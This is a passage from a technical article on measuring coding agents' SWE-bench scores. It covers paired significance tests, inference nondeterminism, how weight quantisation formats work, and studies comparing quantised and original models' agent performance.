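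z = (b − c) ÷ √(b + c) = (40 − 25) ÷ √65 = 1.86

The gap of 3 points is therefore about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the 1.96 needed. An exact version of the test, which is safer when the counts are small, calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly. It gives a probability of about 8% for a split at least this uneven. A split of 41 to 24 would lower the probability to just under 5%.

If the tester had treated the two runs as independent, the same gap would have been only 1.0 standard error. Pairing helps because some instances are easy for both models and others are too hard for either. In the unpaired calculation, this spread in difficulty counts as noise. In the paired calculation most of it cancels:

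Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is larger the more the two models agree on which instances are hard.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, applied paired comparisons to systems on SWE-bench Verified and found that, as a rule of thumb, the standard error of the difference is about the same as that of a single score. Near 70%, a gap of about 4 points is then enough, instead of the nearly 6 needed without pairing. A tester needs the result for each instance to run the paired test itself, but Red Hat's leaderboard lists only totals.

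### Why one set-up gives two different scores

The inference engine, the program that runs the model, usually draws each token at random according to the probabilities the model assigns. At temperature zero it always takes the most likely token, which should make the output repeatable, but the same prompt often still produces different text.

The reason is that computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example. Computing (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

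A graphics card splits long sums into parts and computes the parts at the same time. How it splits them can depend on how many requests the engine is processing together, and on a shared server that number changes constantly. The same prompt can then produce slightly different probabilities, and if two tokens are almost equally likely, this may change which one is more likely.

Thinking Machines sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman to a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company replaced the engine's calculations with versions that always add in the same order, all 1,000 answers were the same. The change slowed the engine. In a test with a smaller model, a batch of requests took 42 seconds instead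 of 26.

Someone who runs a model at home and sends one request at a time avoids the changing load. But the order in which the engine adds numbers can still depend on how it divides a long prompt and how much of the prompt is already in memory. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) attributes the variation in the SGLang engine's output at temperature zero to the changing number of requests and to prompt text already in memory.

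An agent's next command depends on everything before it, so one changed token can lead to a completely different attempt, whereas in a chat it may only alter the wording. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) traces an example in django__django-9296, which asks for a way to loop directly over Django's `Paginator` class. Qwen3-32B attempted it twice at temperature zero, and the first 93 tokens were the same both times. One run then continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run went straight to one file, put the new method in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax. The second searched a whole directory, read more of the code and resolved the instance.

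### How much do repeated runs differ?

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three open-weight models in two agent programs at two temperatures, for a total of twelve set-ups. They ran each set-up ten times on all 500 Verified instances. The table shows five of the set-ups. The standard deviation measures how far a single run's score typically is from the average.

| Model | Agent program | Temperature | Average score | Standard deviation | Lowest and highest run |
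|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral 2 | nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% | 1.1 points | 61.8%, 65.0% |
| DeepSWE-Preview | nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 1.0 | 28.8%, 32.4% |
| DeepSWE-Preview | nano-agent | 0 | 20.4% | 1.0 | 18.2%, 21.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 1.4 | 21.4%, 26.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3% | 1.8 | 19.8%, 25.2% |

Across all twelve set-ups, the standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, and the gap between the best and worst of ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Two runs usually differ by less than that gap. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, they differ by 1.7 points on average, and by more than 4.2 points about one time in twenty.

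Setting the temperature to zero did not make the scores steadier, and it lowered DeepSWE-Preview's score by 11 points. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because doing so changes the behaviour the test is supposed to measure.

Most of the variation comes from borderline instances, which a model resolves on some attempts but not others. Devstral 2 resolved an estimated 49.1% of instances on all five attempts and 76.2% on at least one, so about 27% were borderline. *AgentLens* (2026) found a similar pattern when it ran the open-weight GLM-5.1 five times on 32 scenarios from a different coding benchmark. The model passed 15 scenarios every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16.

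Two runs of one model can therefore disagree on many instances even if their scores are close. Devstral 2's standard deviation of 1.1 points implies that two of its runs would disagree on about 60 of the 500 instances. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web development tasks, two runs of one model at temperature zero disagreed on 113 of 980 tasks, nearly the same share. If a quantised copy and its original disagree on 65 instances, that alone is not evidence that quantisation damaged the model. In Kaplan's method for testing changes to inference, which *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes and adapts, the tester first compares the original model with itself to check for such disagreement.

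All three models are much weaker than the best current ones. A model that resolves over 90% of instances has fewer borderline cases, so its score should vary less. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore advises testers to measure the variation in their own set-up before treating a gain of two or three points as real.

### Three runs are not 1,500 instances

Averaging several runs reduces the noise, but the reduction can be small. For Devstral 2 on Verified, averaging three runs lowers the standard error from 2.2 points to about 2.0, given the measured variation between runs. Treating the 1,500 results as independent would give 1.2 points, which is too low because the three results for one instance are correlated. A hard instance is hard in every run.

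Wang separates two kinds of noise that explain this. Prediction noise comes from a model giving different answers to the same problem, and averaging over more runs reduces it. Data noise comes from the choice of problems, so rerunning the same problems doesn't reduce it. The standard deviations that Bjarnason and colleagues measured contain only prediction noise. They are enough for comparing models on these 500 instances, but they understate the uncertainty of a claim about bugs in general.

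Extra runs help more when comparing closely related models, because most of the data noise cancels. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model. On Verified, an unpaired analysis showed no clear difference between them, while a paired analysis gave a gap of 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each instance's results over five successive saved versions of each model raised the gap to 3.5 standard errors. A quantised copy is at least as closely related to its original, so repeated runs should also help when comparing those two.

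The analysis has to keep the runs of each instance together. A tester can average the results for each instance and then compare the averages, or use the cluster bootstrap. In the bootstrap, a program draws 500 instances at random, with repeats allowed, keeps all the runs of each one, and recalculates the gap. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval.

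### Many comparisons produce false alarms

At the 5% level, one in twenty comparisons between equally good models will look significant. Someone who compares eight quantised versions with their originals has a 34% chance of at least one false positive if the comparisons are independent and none of the versions is worse.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) made eight such comparisons on programming contest problems, with three runs of 115 problems each. In the most striking one, the BF16 model alone solved 16 of the 345 paired attempts and the 4-bit copy alone solved 5. The exact McNemar test gave a probability of 2.7%. The Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest of the eight probabilities by eight, the next by seven, and so on, raised this to 21%. A separate analysis that kept the three runs of each problem together gave 5.1% before correction for the number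 of comparisons.

Red Hat compared BF16 and FP8 copies of a model in three agent programs. A difference as large as the one in Claude Code would occur by chance about 4.4% of the time, or 13% after multiplying by three to account for the three comparisons. Averaged over the three programs, the FP8 copy scored 0.7 points lower, which is about half a standard error.

### What it takes to claim "no loss"

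A test that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. To claim that quantisation does no harm, a tester needs an equivalence test. The tester first decides how large a loss would be acceptable, say 3 points, and then shows that the true difference is very likely within 3 points of zero in either direction. This requires the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely between −3 and +3.

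The example with 40 and 25 instances fails both kinds of test. The 95% interval for the loss runs from just below zero to about 6 points, so the result does not prove a loss. It does not rule out a loss of 5 points either, because the 90% interval runs from 0.4 to 5.6 points. Even if the two scores had been equal, 65 disagreements would have left a 90% interval of ±2.7 points.

In OpenCode, the FP8 copy scored 0.4 points lower, and the unpaired 90% interval for the loss runs from −2.1 to 2.9 points. Those two scores would support a claim that FP8 loses less than 3 points in OpenCode, but not that it loses less than 2.

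*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used equivalence tests with a margin of 7.5 points to compare 16-bit and 4-bit versions of models in agents that handle customer requests. None of the ten combinations of model and subject area showed a significant change in score after correction for multiple comparisons, but only seven passed the equivalence test. In the other three, the intervals were too wide to exclude a loss of 7.5 points. The margin is generous, since on Verified it would allow a copy to resolve 37 fewer instances than the original and still count as equivalent.

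### Fifteen exercises, then ten

A personal test from June 2026 shows how misleading a small sample can be. The blog Desigeek compared versions of Qwen3.6-27B on 34 short Python exercises from the benchmark for the coding assistant Aider. These exercises are far smaller than SWE-bench problems. The FP8 version solved 44.1% on the first attempt and the BF16 version 26.5%, and Desigeek concluded that FP8 was the stronger format.

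The percentages correspond to 15 exercises solved by the FP8 version and 9 by the BF16 version. If the two runs are treated as independent, the scores differ by 1.5 standard errors. In a paired test, the gap of six exercises would be significant only if the FP8 version solved every exercise that the BF16 version solved. If the FP8 version solved seven exercises that BF16 missed and missed one that BF16 solved, the p-value would be 7%, above the usual 5% threshold.

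Desigeek's next table compares ways of storing the KV cache, which holds the engine's intermediate results for the text so far. Its baseline appears to be the same FP8 set-up as before, with the same model and the default cache format, but it scores 29.4%, or 10 exercises. Some unreported setting may have changed. If none did, two runs of the same set-up differed by five exercises, almost as many as separated FP8 from BF16. With the second run's score, FP8 leads BF16 by only one exercise.

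Desigeek also reports "pass@2" and describes it as success on at least one of two independent attempts, but Aider's second attempt depends on the first. According to Aider's *GPT code editing benchmarks*, a model that fails the tests gets a second message with up to 50 lines of the error output and an instruction to fix the code. Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* describes the same procedure for the newer set of exercises that Desigeek used.

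The scores fit Aider's description better. At a success rate of 26.5% per attempt, two independent attempts would solve at most 1 − 0.735² = 46% of exercises on average, but the BF16 version solved 70.6%. Much of that score therefore reflects how well the model uses test feedback. SWE-bench provides no such feedback, so Aider's second-attempt scores are not comparable with pass@2 on SWE-bench.

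## What does quantisation change in a model?

Quantisation replaces a model's weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs, with nearby values that take fewer bits to store. Weights make up nearly all of a model's parameters. A model with 27 billion parameters needs 54 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter, 27 GB at 8 bits and about 14 GB at 4 bits. A graphics card with 24 GB can hold only the 4-bit version, which is the main reason people quantise models at home.

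A smaller copy also generates text faster, because the computer reads the weights from memory again for every new token. llama.cpp is an inference engine popular on home computers, and the guide to its conversion tool, *quantize*, lists speeds for Llama 3.1 8B. The model generated 29 tokens a second at 16 bits and 72 in a common 4-bit format. Prompt reading slowed slightly, from 923 tokens a second to 822, because the engine processes many prompt tokens together and memory is no longer the bottleneck.

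### Rounding with a shared scale

The simplest method divides the weights into small blocks and gives each block a scale s, which is the distance between neighbouring allowed values. Each weight w becomes a whole number q:

q = round(w ÷ s)

The engine calculates each weight as s × q, where q is the stored whole number and s is the block's scale. Four bits can store 16 whole numbers, such as −8 to 7. In a block with the weights 0.12, −0.70, 0.33 and 0.04, the largest weight, ignoring the sign, is 0.70, so s = 0.70 / 7 = 0.1.

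| Original weight | w ÷ s | Stored number q | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| −0.70 | −7.0 | −7 | −0.70 | 0 |
| 0.33 | 3.3 | 3 | 0.30 | −0.03 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.04 |

The error is at most half of s. Each additional bit doubles the number of allowed values, which roughly halves s and the typical error.

One very large weight makes rounding less accurate across its whole block because it determines the scale. If the second weight were −7.0 instead of −0.70, s would be 1.0 and the other three weights would all become zero. With smaller blocks, a large weight affects fewer others, but more scales are needed, which take up space. llama.cpp's Q4_0 format stores one 16-bit scale for every 32 weights, so it uses (32 × 4 + 16) ÷ 32 = 4.5 bits per weight. One scale for every 128 weights adds only about 0.15 bits per weight.

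Some formats also store a minimum m for each block and restore the weight as s × q + m. This helps when a block's weights are not centred on zero. In the Q4_1 format, the minimum takes another 16 bits per block, which brings the total to 5 bits per weight.

llama.cpp's newer K formats save space by quantising the scales too. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, describes their two-level structure, in which 256 weights form a super-block made up of smaller blocks. In Q4_K there are eight blocks of 32 weights, each with a 6-bit scale and a 6-bit minimum, and two 16-bit numbers convert these into full values. The total is (256 × 4 + 8 × 12 + 32) ÷ 256 = 4.5 bits per weight. Q4_K therefore stores a scale and a minimum for every block in the same space that Q4_0 needs for a scale alone.

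### Choosing which way to round

Rounding to the nearest value keeps the error of each weight small. But a layer of the model multiplies many weights by their inputs and adds up the results, so the errors that matter are those in the sums. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, presented a method that looks for rounded weights Ŵ that minimise

‖WX − ŴX‖²

where W holds the original weights and X the layer's inputs on some sample text. GPTQ rounds one column of weights at a time. After each column, it adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to make up for the error.

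Suppose the weights 0.33 and 0.04 from the example always receive the same input, so that only their sum, 0.37, matters. Plain rounding turns them into 0.3 and 0, which add up to 0.3. GPTQ rounds the first to 0.3, adds the missing 0.03 to the second and rounds the resulting 0.07 to 0.1. The sum is then 0.4, so the error is 0.03 instead of 0.07, even though the second weight is further from its original value than with plain rounding.

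GPTQ made the biggest difference at very low precision. Frantar and colleagues tested it on OPT-175B, a large model Meta released in 2022, and measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. The original model had a perplexity of 8.34. Plain rounding to 3 bits raised it to about 7,300, which means the model no longer worked, while GPTQ raised it only to 8.68. At 4 bits, perplexity was 10.54 with plain rounding and 8.37 with GPTQ.

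Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) found in *AWQ* that a few weights matter far more than the rest. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, plain rounding to 3 bits raised the perplexity from 10.9 to 23.5. Keeping 1% of the weight columns at 16 bits lowered it to 11.4 when those columns were the ones that received the largest inputs, but only to 22.4 when they were the ones with the largest weights.

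Mixing 16-bit and 3-bit weights in one matrix slows down the calculation, so AWQ instead protects the important weights by multiplying them by a factor before rounding and dividing their inputs by the same factor. If the weight 0.04 is important, AWQ might double it to 0.08, which rounds to 0.1. With its input halved, the weight then acts like 0.05, so the error is 0.01 instead of 0.04. In the test model, doubling the important 1% of weights gave a perplexity of 11.9. A factor of four did slightly worse, because the enlarged weights more often became the largest in their block and made the scale coarser for their neighbours. AWQ therefore searches for the factors that change each layer's output least.

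Both methods depend on sample text, called calibration data. Frantar and colleagues used 128 passages of 2,048 tokens from random web pages, which have little in common with an agent's long record of commands and code. Lin and colleagues argue that GPTQ can overfit its sample, whereas AWQ depends less on the choice of text because it uses only the average size of the inputs.

llama.cpp has a similar option, the importance matrix, or imatrix. The user runs sample text through the original model, and the program gives each column of weights a score based on the size of its inputs. The conversion tool then chooses scales that keep errors small where the scores are high. The K formats work without these scores, but most of the IQ formats are designed to use them. The IQ formats also drop the evenly spaced grid. At 4 bits, each weight takes one of 16 unevenly spaced values, while the 2-bit and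 3-bit versions choose whole groups of weights from a table of patterns.

Most quantised files also mix several levels of precision. Q4_K_M stores most weights in Q4_K but some more sensitive parts in Q6_K, so llama.cpp measured an average of 4.89 bits per weight, compared with 4.5 for Q4_K alone. Which parts are sensitive depends on the model's design. The model card for *Qwen3.5 9B unsloth mlx* cites tests in which the output component of the model's linear attention layers degraded much more than other components at 2 bits. *Qwen3.5 35B A3B GGUF* (2026) mainly shrinks the feed-forward layers, which hold most of that model's weights, and keeps the rest at higher precision.

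### FP8, MXFP4 and NVFP4

The formats described so far mostly store whole numbers. FP8, MXFP4 and NVFP4 store floating-point numbers, which consist of a sign, an exponent and a few digits. The values they can store are close together near zero and further apart for larger numbers. FP8, in the version commonly used for weights, has 4 bits for the exponent and 3 for the digits. In both 4-bit formats, a stored number can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign.

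The two 4-bit formats differ in their scales. MXFP4, an industry standard, has one 8-bit scale for every 32 weights, and the scale must be a power of two such as 1/8. That makes 4.25 bits per weight. NVFP4, developed by the chip company Nvidia, has one FP8 scale for every 16 weights, which makes 4.5 bits, plus a single further scale for the whole matrix. The block from the earlier example comes out differently in each format:

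| Original | 4-bit whole numbers, s = 0.1 | MXFP4, s = 0.125 | NVFP4, s ≈ 0.117 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.117 |
| −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.75 | −0.703 |
| 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.352 |
| 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.063 | 0.059 |

Both floating-point formats store a nonzero value for the smallest weight, which the whole numbers round to zero. MXFP4 can't represent the largest weight accurately because its scale must be a power of two, such as 1/16, 1/8 or 1/4. NVFP4 has the smallest total error on this block, but whole numbers would do better on some others.

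### What the labels mean

The number in a label is only a rough guide to the size of the file. This table shows the actual bits per weight and the memory that 27 billion weights would need at that rate.

| Label | Meaning | Bits per weight | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16-bit floating point, the usual original | 16 | 54 GB |
| Q8_0 | 8-bit whole numbers, one scale per 32 weights | 8.50 | 28.7 GB |
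| FP8 | 8-bit floating point | just over 8 | 27 GB |
| Q6_K | 6-bit K format | 6.56 | 22.2 GB |
| Q5_K_M | 5-bit K format, medium mixture | 5.70 | 19.2 GB |
| UD-Q5_K_XL | Unsloth Dynamic, extra-large mixture based on 5-bit K | varies; plain Q5_K uses 5.5 | varies |
| Q4_K_M | 4-bit K format, medium mixture | 4.89 | 16.5 GB |
| IQ4_XS | 4-bit IQ format, extra small | 4.46 | 15.1 GB |
| NVFP4 | 4-bit floating point, one scale per 16 weights | 4.5 | 15.2 GB |
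| MXFP4 | 4-bit floating point, one scale per 32 weights | 4.25 | 14.3 GB |
| W4A16 | 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, here in groups of 128 | about 4.15 | 14.0 GB |

The bits per weight for labels that begin with Q or IQ, except UD-Q5_K_XL, are llama.cpp's measurements on Llama 3.1 8B, and they vary a little between models. The figures for the last three rows count only the quantised layers. Real files are larger because they keep some layers at 16 bits. Mehboob and colleagues found that their W4A16 files were about 3.4 times smaller than the BF16 originals, which is an average of 4.7 bits per weight. The real average for any file is its size in bytes multiplied by eight and divided by the number of parameters.

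The W4A16 label doesn't specify the rounding method, so a file with this label may come from GPTQ, AWQ or plain rounding. Unsloth, a company that publishes quantised models, uses the "UD" label for its own method. The second version of this method (Unsloth, 2025) chooses the precision layer by layer, so the same label can stand for a different mix of precisions in each model.

### Two files called "4-bit"

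Two 4-bit copies of the same model can contain quite different weights, because their makers may have used different methods, group sizes, calibration texts or mixtures of precision. Even the same method can be applied with different settings. Jang and colleagues tested AWQ-style 4-bit versions of Gemma and Qwen models, but the Gemma files had groups of 32 weights and the Qwen files groups of 128. A difference in how well the two families withstood quantisation could therefore come partly from the group size.

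A popular model can have many quantised versions to choose from. *Qwen 3.6 27B GGUF Quality Benchmark* (oobabooga, 2026) compared 87 quantised files of one model from seven uploaders, all in GGUF, llama.cpp's file format.

A file can also change while its name stays the same. In March 2026, Unsloth told users to download four of the Qwen3.5 models again because it had replaced the files with ones made by an improved algorithm (*Qwen3.5 GGUF Benchmarks*, 2026). Users with the old and new files would be testing different weights under the same name. By November 2026, Unsloth had reached version 3.1 of its method, which it claims gives 10–15% higher accuracy than other files of the same size (Unsloth, 2026).

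llama.cpp's tool can quantise an already quantised file, but its guide warns that this can severely reduce quality compared with quantising the 16-bit or 32-bit original.

### Weights, activations and the KV cache

A user can separately quantise a model's weights, its activations (the intermediate results it computes for each token) and its KV cache, which stores some of those results.

Labels such as W4A16 and W8A8 give the number of bits used for weights and activations. Activations are harder to quantise well. A conversion tool can spend hours on the weights because they never change, but the engine has to round the activations while it runs. Activations also tend to contain a few extremely large values, which cause the same damage as the −7.0 in the example. Frantar and colleagues describe an earlier 8-bit method that had to keep these few values at higher precision for larger models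 to work.

*llama.cpp* stores only the weights in quantised form. Qwen's guide to the engine says that it quantises nothing else and converts the weights back for the calculation, but Kurt notes that some operations also briefly round the activations to 8 bits.

The precision of the activations can also depend on the hardware. Jang and colleagues ran FP8 models on Nvidia's A100, an older chip that cannot calculate in FP8, so the engine stored the weights at 8 bits and did the calculations at 16. On a newer chip, the same file may run with 8-bit activations. Results labelled "FP8" from two machines may therefore come from different calculations.

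The KV cache is separate from the model file, and the user chooses its format when starting the engine. Llama 3.1 8B stores 65,536 numbers in the cache for each token, or 128 KiB at 16 bits, so a full context of 131,072 tokens takes 16 GiB, slightly more than the model's 16-bit weights. An 8-bit cache takes about half of that. A model file labelled Q8_0 may run with a 16-bit or a 4-bit cache, so the file name does not show which the tester used.

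### Models trained for low precision

GPTQ, AWQ and llama.cpp's tool all quantise a model after it has been trained. Quantisation-aware training instead prepares the model for low precision while it is being trained. The model makes its predictions with rounded weights, while the training program keeps a more precise copy of the weights and applies its corrections to that copy. Over many steps, the model learns weights that still work after rounding.

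OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking both went through this kind of training. They are mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks, called experts. The experts hold most of the weights. OpenAI released the experts' weights in MXFP4 and Moonshot AI released them as 4-bit whole numbers, and both companies left other parts of the models at higher precision. Moonshot AI measured its published benchmark scores with the 4-bit weights.

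If a developer releases a model with weights already quantised to about 4 bits, the released file is the sensible reference. Converting it to the 16-bit format BF16 keeps the same values and takes up nearly four times the space. Any difference in score between the two versions must therefore come from the engine, the settings or chance.

Converting that file to another 4-bit format can harm the model because it rounds the weights a second time. MXFP4 values are multiples of 0.5 between −6 and 6. An evenly spaced grid needs 25 levels to include them all, but 4 bits allow only 16, so a block that uses the whole range cannot keep all its values.

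### Perplexity and divergence

Running SWE-bench on every quantised file would take days, so people usually check quality by measuring how well the copy predicts ordinary text. The text is often WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. At each position, the model assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next. For N tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N)

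A perplexity of 1 means perfect prediction. If a model gave every correct token a probability of 25%, its perplexity would be 4. llama.cpp's *Perplexity*, the guide to the engine's testing tool, warns that the figures are not directly comparable between models, because models divide text into tokens differently. The figures are also not comparable between testing programs, so they are mainly useful for comparing a quantised copy with its original in the same program.

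Gains and losses can cancel in this average. Suppose the original gives two correct tokens probabilities of 40% and 40%, and the copy gives them 20% and 80%. Both have a perplexity of 2.5, although the copy now behaves differently at both positions. Kullback-Leibler divergence catches such changes by comparing the probabilities of all possible next tokens. With P(x) for the original's probability of token x and Q(x) for the copy's:

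KL divergence = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) ÷ Q(x))

The testing tool calculates this sum at each position and averages the results. Identical models have a divergence of 0. Treating all the other tokens in the example as one alternative gives an average divergence of 0.24, which is very large compared with the values for real 4-bit files.

llama.cpp published these results for Llama 3 8B, whose perplexity at 16 bits was 6.23. No importance matrix was used for the files in this table.

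| Format | Perplexity | Mean KL divergence | Same most likely token | Mean change in the correct token's probability | Worst 0.1% of positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 6.23 | 0.001 | 97.7% | −0.02 points | −6.6 points or worse |
| Q6_K | 6.25 | 0.005 | 96.0% | −0.01 | −16.6 or worse |
| Q4_K_M | 6.41 | 0.031 | 91.9% | −0.60 | −56.1 or worse |
| Q2_K | 9.75 | 0.445 | 71.1% | −9.12 | −98.9 or worse |

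Q4_K_M raises perplexity by less than 3%, but its most likely token differs from the original model's at 8% of positions, and at one position in a thousand the correct token loses at least 56 percentage points of probability. The share of differing tokens would probably be lower for code, where the next token is often obvious. Many of the differences probably occur where two suitable words were almost equally likely. But in an agent's run, even choosing the other suitable word can change the outcome, as in the two `Paginator` runs, and a single wrong character can make a command fail.

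The extremes also help to distinguish noise from a real loss. If quantisation only added noise, large gains would be as common as large losses. This is nearly the case for Q8_0, where the best 0.1% of positions gain at least 6.4 points and the worst 0.1% lose at least 6.6. For Q4_K_M, the figures are 27.1 and 56.1, so the copy has become worse at predicting the text.

Two 4-bit formats can also differ in divergence when their files are almost the same size. A Q4_0 file takes up 4.34 GiB and has a divergence of 0.072, while a Q4_K_S file made with an importance matrix takes up 4.37 GiB and has a divergence of 0.032. Q4_K_S's lower divergence may come partly from the test, since llama.cpp's developers built the importance matrix from WikiText and then tested on WikiText too. In Q4_K_M, the older Llama 2 7B had a divergence of only 0.013, well under half of Llama 3 8B's, so a format that suits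 one model may damage another.

Neither measure shows how well the quantised copy does on actual tasks. Kurt tested three 5-bit versions of Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics problems. All three had a perplexity of 7.43, but they scored 79.1%, 78.5% and 75.7%, while the 16-bit original scored 77.6%. The gap between the best and worst of the three is only about two standard errors, and Kurt compared 13 formats, so chance may explain much of it.

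Divergence can be measured on more suitable text, as oobabooga did with about 250,000 tokens that included code, tool calls and long documents. But divergence tests usually have the model predict each token from a fixed text rather than from its own earlier output. If the quantised model would have chosen the wrong file, the test still continues from the given text, so the mistake doesn't affect later predictions. In an agent's run, the model would go on to read and edit the wrong file.

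## Does quantisation lower coding agents' scores?

Testing whether a quantised model repairs fewer bugs than the original requires running both as agents on the same tasks. Few people have done this on all of SWE-bench Verified. Much of the other evidence comes from different benchmarks or from people who publish quantised files.

### Twenty-two versions of one small model

The security researcher Edward Schwartz published the widest comparison on Verified in *auto-bench*, a series of posts from May and June 2026 about a tool of the same name. The tool starts a version of a model with fixed settings, runs an agent program with it and records the results. Schwartz used OpenHands as the agent program, llama.cpp to run the GGUF files and the Qwen team's recommended sampling settings. He first tested Qwen3.5-2B, which has only 2 billion parameters.

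In the first experiment, Schwartz gave each version eight attempts at one SymPy instance, chosen because it was easy. The original model, running in vLLM, succeeded once and the BF16 GGUF file never did, while two 5-bit files succeeded every time. Schwartz concluded that the original was broken for this kind of work and that quantisation had fixed it, but warned that a single instance is weak evidence.

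In the second experiment, Schwartz ran every version once on all 500 Verified instances. The table lists the versions by their KL divergence from BF16.

| Version | KL divergence | First experiment, successes out of 8 | Resolved out of 500 | Time-outs | Run time in hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original in vLLM | – | 1 | 26 | 49 | 8.7 |
| BF16 | – | 0 | 28 | 47 | 9.1 |
| UD-Q8_K_XL | 0.0011 | 3 | 36 | 35 | 8.4 |
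| Q8_0 | 0.0012 | 4 | 37 | 46 | 10.0 |
| UD-Q6_K_XL | 0.0020 | 3 | 29 | 35 | 9.0 |
| Q6_K | 0.0035 | 7 | 58 | 62 | 13.7 |
| UD-Q5_K_XL | 0.0077 | 8 | 62 | 71 | 15.5 |
| Q5_K_M | 0.0082 | 8 | 62 | 61 | 13.1 |
| Q5_K_S | 0.0100 | 6 | 46 | 30 | 9.4 |
| UD-Q4_K_XL | 0.0164 | 6 | 57 | 48 | 12.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 0.0230 | 1 | 27 | 20 | 6.0 |
| Q4_1 | 0.0273 | 3 | 36 | 59 | 12.8 |
| Q4_K_S | 0.0274 | 2 | 19 | 38 | 8.7 |
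| IQ4_NL | 0.0309 | 1 | 26 | 29 | 7.1 |
| IQ4_XS | 0.0318 | 0 | 24 | 39 | 8.2 |
| Q4_0 | 0.0454 | 4 | 24 | 25 | 6.8 |
| UD-Q3_K_XL | 0.0520 | 6 | 48 | 57 | 12.3 |
| Q3_K_M | 0.0774 | 2 | 30 | 67 | 13.1 |
| Q3_K_S | 0.1334 | 5 | 20 | 73 | 12.4 |
| UD-IQ3_XXS | 0.1549 | 0 | 5 | 230 | 24.7 |
| UD-Q2_K_XL | 0.2388 | 0 | 2 | 29 | 7.4 |
| UD-IQ2_M | 0.2677 | 0 | 1 | 300 | 31.1 |
| UD-IQ2_XXS | 0.7018 | 0 | 1 | 371 | 36.6 |

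The three 2-bit versions at the bottom of the table resolved one or two instances each, while BF16 resolved 28. That gap is about five standard errors, too large to be chance. Two of the 2-bit versions timed out on most instances because the model kept repeating itself. The third, UD-Q2_K_XL, had only 29 time-outs but still resolved almost nothing.

### Did rounding repair the model?

Q5_K_M resolved more than twice as many instances as BF16. The gap is 3.8 standard errors even if the runs are treated as independent, so it would remain significant after correcting for 21 comparisons with BF16. Neither chance nor an improvement to the model from quantisation is a good explanation for the gap.

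Q6_K and UD-Q6_K_XL both have a perplexity of 13.48 and are very close to the original, yet one resolved 58 instances and the other 29. Even if they had resolved none of the same instances, the least favourable case for McNemar's test, the gap would be 3.1 standard errors. Across the eight runs with a divergence below 0.01, including BF16 and vLLM, the scores have a standard deviation of 16 instances, whereas chance would produce about 6.

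A repair would also have to be absent at a divergence of 0.0020, fully present at 0.0035, absent at 0.0230 and present again at 0.0520, so an uncontrolled difference between the runs is a more likely explanation.

Whatever that difference was, it probably affected the same files in both experiments. The six files that did best on the single SymPy instance also did best on all 500. If the four weakest files are left out because they had no chance of leading, the probability of this match by chance is about 1 in 18,600. A temporary server problem is unlikely to have separated the same six files from the rest twice, unless both experiments ran the files in the same order.

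One possible explanation is the chat template, which turns messages and tool calls into the text a model reads. Each GGUF file usually contains its own copy. Unsloth, which made the files, corrected tool-calling faults in its Qwen3.5 templates in February 2026, so files from different dates could have different templates, though nobody has shown that this happened here. Runs with the highest-scoring files also tended to take longer, at 12 to 16 hours for five of the six, compared with 8 to 10 hours for the versions closest to the original. The agents may have kept working where others stopped, or the computer may have been slower.

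Rerunning Q6_K and UD-Q6_K_XL with the same template, in alternating order, would be an easy way to test the repair theory. Until then, the scores between 19 and 62 don't reliably show which file is best.

### 275 time-outs

In *Benchmarking Quantized LLMs for Local Coding Agents Part 3*, Schwartz then tested four versions of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token.

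| Version | Resolved | Score | Time-outs | Run time in hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original in vLLM | 230 | 46.0% | 145 | 27.2 |
| Q8_0 | 202 | 40.4% | 11 | 9.6 |
| Q5_K_M | 194 | 38.8% | 8 | 8.9 |
| BF16 | 181 | 36.2% | 275 | 35.1 |

Both quantised files again scored higher than the BF16 file, but more than half of the BF16 runs (275) hit the time limit. BF16 would have matched Q8_0 if 21 more of those runs, or 8%, had ended in a correct patch. The larger BF16 file runs more slowly, which puts it at a disadvantage under a fixed time limit.

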